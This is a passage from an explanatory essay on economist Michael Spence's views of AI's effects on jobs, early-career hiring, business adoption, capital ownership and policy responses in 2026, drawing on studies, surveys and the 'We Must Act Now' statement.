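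Spence's reasoning answers some of these objections. He accepts that some automation is useful, and he recognized in his 2022 essay that the same machine can count as automation or augmentation depending on the unit of analysis. His condition that AI should help people in lower- and middle-income jobs is also close to Agrawal and colleagues' view that what matters is whose skills a technology makes more valuable. That condition would be a better test for public funding than whether a tool counts as "augmentation", because a tool can assist people and still mostly benefit high earners.

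Spence says less about new work, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider the main reason that automation has not steadily reduced labor's share of income. They cite research finding that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. In the July column, Spence relies mainly on infrastructure to create new demand for labor, and this would provide more jobs of a familiar kind. But new tasks may not help people who lose their jobs either. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require far more education.

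## Jobs, inequality and government action in 2026

By the spring of 2026, employers were often citing AI when they cut jobs. In May, Standard Chartered's chief executive said AI would let the bank replace "lower-value human capital", and later apologized. Two days after that remark, Spence talked about AI and jobs at a dinner of the Asian Monetary Policy Forum, an annual event that Singapore's central bank helps organize. Tan reports his comments in *AI's impact on jobs won't be clear-cut, says Nobel laureate Michael Spence*.

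Spence said "nobody knows" whether there will be enough jobs, but that there will certainly be a lot of disruption. AI sometimes eliminates jobs that need high expertise and sometimes jobs that need little, so he expected a complicated pattern, much as he had guessed in 2022.

Spence found the debate frustrating because people tend to assume that output is fixed. When he asks what would happen if software engineers became much more productive, people say that firms would need fewer of them. This answer ignores the price elasticity of demand and income elasticity, which measures how much more people buy as they become richer. Spence was criticizing the reasoning, not predicting that firms would need more engineers.

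Radiology shows how such forecasts can fail. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wanted people to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. AI is now common in medical imaging, but there is a shortage of radiologists. An aging population needs more scans, and radiologists also check findings against patients' histories, judge how urgent a case is and sign the reports. Workers in other occupations may fare worse, since demand for their work may not be growing.

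### Fewer first jobs

So far, AI has not caused large job losses across the US economy. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count leaves out firms that shrank by not replacing people who left, and companies may also have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In June, the bank used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, which is small in a labor force of about 170 million.

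The disruption is clearer among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with a total of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

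Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people working in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had grown as fast as the other three groups. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

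Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this, and there are good reasons for caution:

- The gap shrinks when they account for education. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, but by only 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, the estimate is 8 points and no longer statistically significant.
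- Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations appeared before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.
- The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

The education result is hard to interpret. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach.

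Interest rates probably explain only part of the relative fall in early-career employment. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, estimates that changes in monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the fall through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI. Liu and Webber (2026), however, in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, find no reduction in job postings at firms or industries that use more AI. They look at all postings together, so they could miss a decline in junior jobs if firms were advertising more senior ones.

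If AI is responsible, Spence's account of adjustment does not really cover the harm it is doing. He describes workers who lose a job and have to look for another. In the ADP data, the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance in the United States, and has no old job to retrain from.

The pattern also complicates the leveling-up effect. An AI assistant that improves beginners' work helps the beginners a firm hires, but the firm may then need fewer of them, or it may give the assistant to its experienced staff and hire no beginners.

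Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss how the government might encourage or subsidize employers to coordinate on junior positions. Junior jobs are partly apprenticeships, and a firm that trains a beginner may lose them to a competitor. Firms accept this risk when beginners do useful work while they learn. If AI takes over that work, too few firms may be willing to train beginners.

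### Whether collaboration will last

Spence told the forum that it was hard to predict the balance between automation and machine-human collaboration. He had seen "so many excessive automations" that he thought firms would learn from their mistakes and settle on something sensible. This is more optimistic than his 2025 view that governments should use incentives to tilt AI toward augmentation. Firms have good reason to reverse automation that loses them money, but not automation that is profitable and bad for their workers.

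Most firms do not report replacing people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses a survey of businesses from winter 2025–26. Of the firms that reported any effect on workers' tasks, 66 percent said AI had only augmented them, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs but only some*. About 5 percent of firms using AI reported a change in employment, split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

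However, firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or invested more in it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Spence has long argued that firms need to reorganize to get the full benefit of AI. The correlation suggests that the effects of early, limited uses of AI may not predict its later effects on jobs, though it doesn't prove that reorganizing leads to job cuts.

There is also some evidence that collaboration is better for employment than automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from occupations where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell where automation was more common, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people mostly worked with AI. This supports Spence's preference for augmentation,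 although the occupations differ in other ways and Claude's users may not be typical.

How people use AI today also depends on what it cannot yet do alone, and that is changing quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduces a test that gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had scored 41.3 percent.

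This weakens one of Spence's earlier reasons for expecting people to stay involved, that language models make too many mistakes to work alone. An agent at 2.5 percent was nearly useless without a person to do most of the work, but a client might reasonably let one at 41.3 percent try first and pay a professional only when the result is poor. The client still needs someone who can tell good work from bad, but checking a project usually takes less time than doing it.

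The index tests AI working without a person, so it does not show that automation is better than collaboration. A professional using the same model might do well on far more than 41.3 percent of the projects. Freelance projects are also more self-contained than most jobs, which involve colleagues, changing priorities and responsibility for the result. Collaboration may remain the better approach for many jobs, but the case for it now depends more on people's contributions and less on AI's mistakes.

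### How widely businesses use AI

At the forum, Spence asked whether AI would show up in construction, health care, traditional retail, hospitality and education, which employ a large share of Americans. If it reached them slowly, he said, there would be no productivity surge, and the gains would tend toward inequality.

Business use of AI varies widely by industry and firm size. Lichtenberg reports that by late 2026, 25 percent of US workplaces used it, but the share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the national rate in early May at 19.8 percent, with finance and insurance at 33.9 percent and retail at about 14 percent. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones, which fits Spence's concern that small firms would be left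 behind.

Not all of the industries he named are behind. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists construction among the slowest industries to adopt AI nationally, but education among the leaders. However, the survey covers businesses, so it leaves out public schools.

These figures probably overstate how much AI has changed the way firms work, because a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its operations. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Spence similarly says in an interview for The Straits Times, Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don't*, that people took up ChatGPT quickly, but companies need time to build systems they trust and to change entrenched habits.

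Spence thinks that governments should set the direction. Tan reports that his examples were China, whose latest five-year plan includes spreading AI through the economy, and Singapore, which recently set up a national council on AI. He thinks it is valuable for a government to state its intention and assign talented people to the task, "even if we don't know how to do it yet". But he offered no evidence that either approach works, and such evidence would be hard to get so soon.

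Spence told Khanna that nationalizing critical AI infrastructure was probably a bad idea because governments are generally not good at navigating a period of innovation, but he said parts of that infrastructure could become regulated utilities. Spence advises Google, which would gain from policies that spread AI.

### Who owns the capital

In the same interview, Spence argued that AI could transform the economy while barely showing up in official statistics. He gave the example of a $1,500 computer, which does far more today than one at the same price did twenty years ago. Free services such as search engines create the same measurement problem. He expected health care to improve, and doctors perhaps to have more leisure time, without any data to prove it.

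US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so computers are not the best example. This adjustment is partly why electronics output seemed to grow so much in the figures Spence and Hlatshwayo used in 2011. The argument is stronger for health care and education, where quality is much harder to measure. It also makes Spence's forecast harder to test, since weak productivity figures could mean either that AI has achieved little or that the statistics do not capture what it has achieved.

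The richest tenth of Americans hold about two-thirds of the country's net worth, and the bottom half hold around 2.5 percent. Spence expects AI to make the economy much more capital-intensive, which would widen this gap if more income goes to the owners of capital. In 2014, he, Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected ordinary capital to lose out along with cheap labor, because firms can copy software at almost no cost. The two views are compatible if the capital that gains is scarce, such as data, computing power or a leading AI model, but Spence did not tell Khanna why his view had changed.

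Spence thinks a universal basic income "may not be a bad idea", but it would only guarantee a minimum income while a few people captured most of the wealth. He wants people to own a much larger stake in the economy. Governments could take a share of the returns to capital and redistribute it, or give everyone an investment account at birth, held in something like a stock index fund.

This goes further than the retraining, income support and infrastructure he proposed in 2025, which were mostly meant to help people earn a living from work. Dynan and colleagues help to show when each kind of remedy would be useful. They compare four scenarios for the United States over the next 30 years, without saying how likely each one is:

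| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Inequality increases | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

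Spence's 2025 proposals suit the third scenario, where people need help to move between jobs. Giving people a stake in capital matters most in the fourth. In that scenario, GDP after three decades would be about 35 percent higher than without AI, but people who kept their jobs would have no more private income than before, and those who lost them would presumably be worse off.

The fourth scenario is also bad for tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only about 15 percent of the extra capital income, compared with 25.9 percent of the top fifth's income overall. As a result, the extra growth cuts federal debt by 49 percent of GDP over 30 years, instead of the 94 percent it would cut if the income went to capital and labor together.

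An obvious response is to tax capital more. Options include higher corporate and income tax rates, a wealth tax, and a consumption tax that exempts moderate spending. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital discourage saving and investment, and that capital can move abroad.

They see three advantages in public ownership. A new Congress can lower a tax more easily than it can give away shares. People may feel they have earned a dividend but not a government benefit. And companies work hard to reduce their taxes but want to pay their shareholders, so a government that owns shares is harder to avoid paying.

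The government could hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund or put them in individual accounts, as Spence suggests. If people can sell their shares at any time, those who are short of money may sell early and end up with nothing, but if they must wait until old age, the accounts will not help them through unemployment. An index fund would also miss gains that companies make before they list on the stock market, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

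Accounts that start at birth would also work very slowly. Suppose the US government invested $5,000 for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born each year, and the fund earned 5 percent a year after inflation. This would cost about $18 billion a year. Each child would have about $12,000 at age 18 and $119,000 at 65, but people who are already adults would get nothing. Giving $5,000 to every adult as well would cost about $1.3 trillion.

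Basic income would be even more expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

None of these payments would give people work. In a survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent of Americans thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad because people need work for purpose and dignity. If jobs were permanently scarce, the government could provide them. But Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works would do much good, because construction now needs more skilled labor and equipment than it did in the 1930s. This is a problem for Spence's infrastructure proposal, at least as a response to large and lasting job losses. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. Some of that work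 requires few specific skills, and an aging population will need more of it.

### Acting now or waiting

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Spence was one of its signatories. The four organizers were Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* gives the full text, which makes three claims:

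1. AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

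In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release for the statement, Spence said the speed of AI's advances and uncertainty about their effects called for an "all hands on deck" approach to steering AI.

The statement attracted broad support partly because it is vague and does not mention any particular policy. Agrawal helped organize it and Acemoglu signed it, although they disagree about whether steering AI toward augmentation would help workers.

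John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that AI needs redirecting because the industry's present goal amounts to displacing people from meaningful work. Spence agrees with Cochrane that the effects of AI are very uncertain, but sees this as a reason for policymakers to start acting rather than hold back.

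Cochrane's objection is strongest against policies that require officials to know which technologies will turn out well. It is weaker against helping people who lose their jobs, because that help is useful whatever caused the loss. Dynan and colleagues see an advantage in waiting, because policymakers could then target problems that had already appeared. But they point out that much of the US policy debate about competition from China came after the damage was entrenched. If AI makes the owners of capital much richer, they may become powerful enough to block changes later.

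Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could treat early action as insurance. Congress could start a small program of retraining and wage support, or begin buying modest amounts of stock, and expand these only if the worse scenarios came true. It could also pass laws that would take effect automatically if unemployment or capital's share of income rose above a set level. But a fall in hiring that affects mainly people aged 22 to 25 might barely move the overall unemployment rate, so a law tied to that rate could take effect too late to help them.
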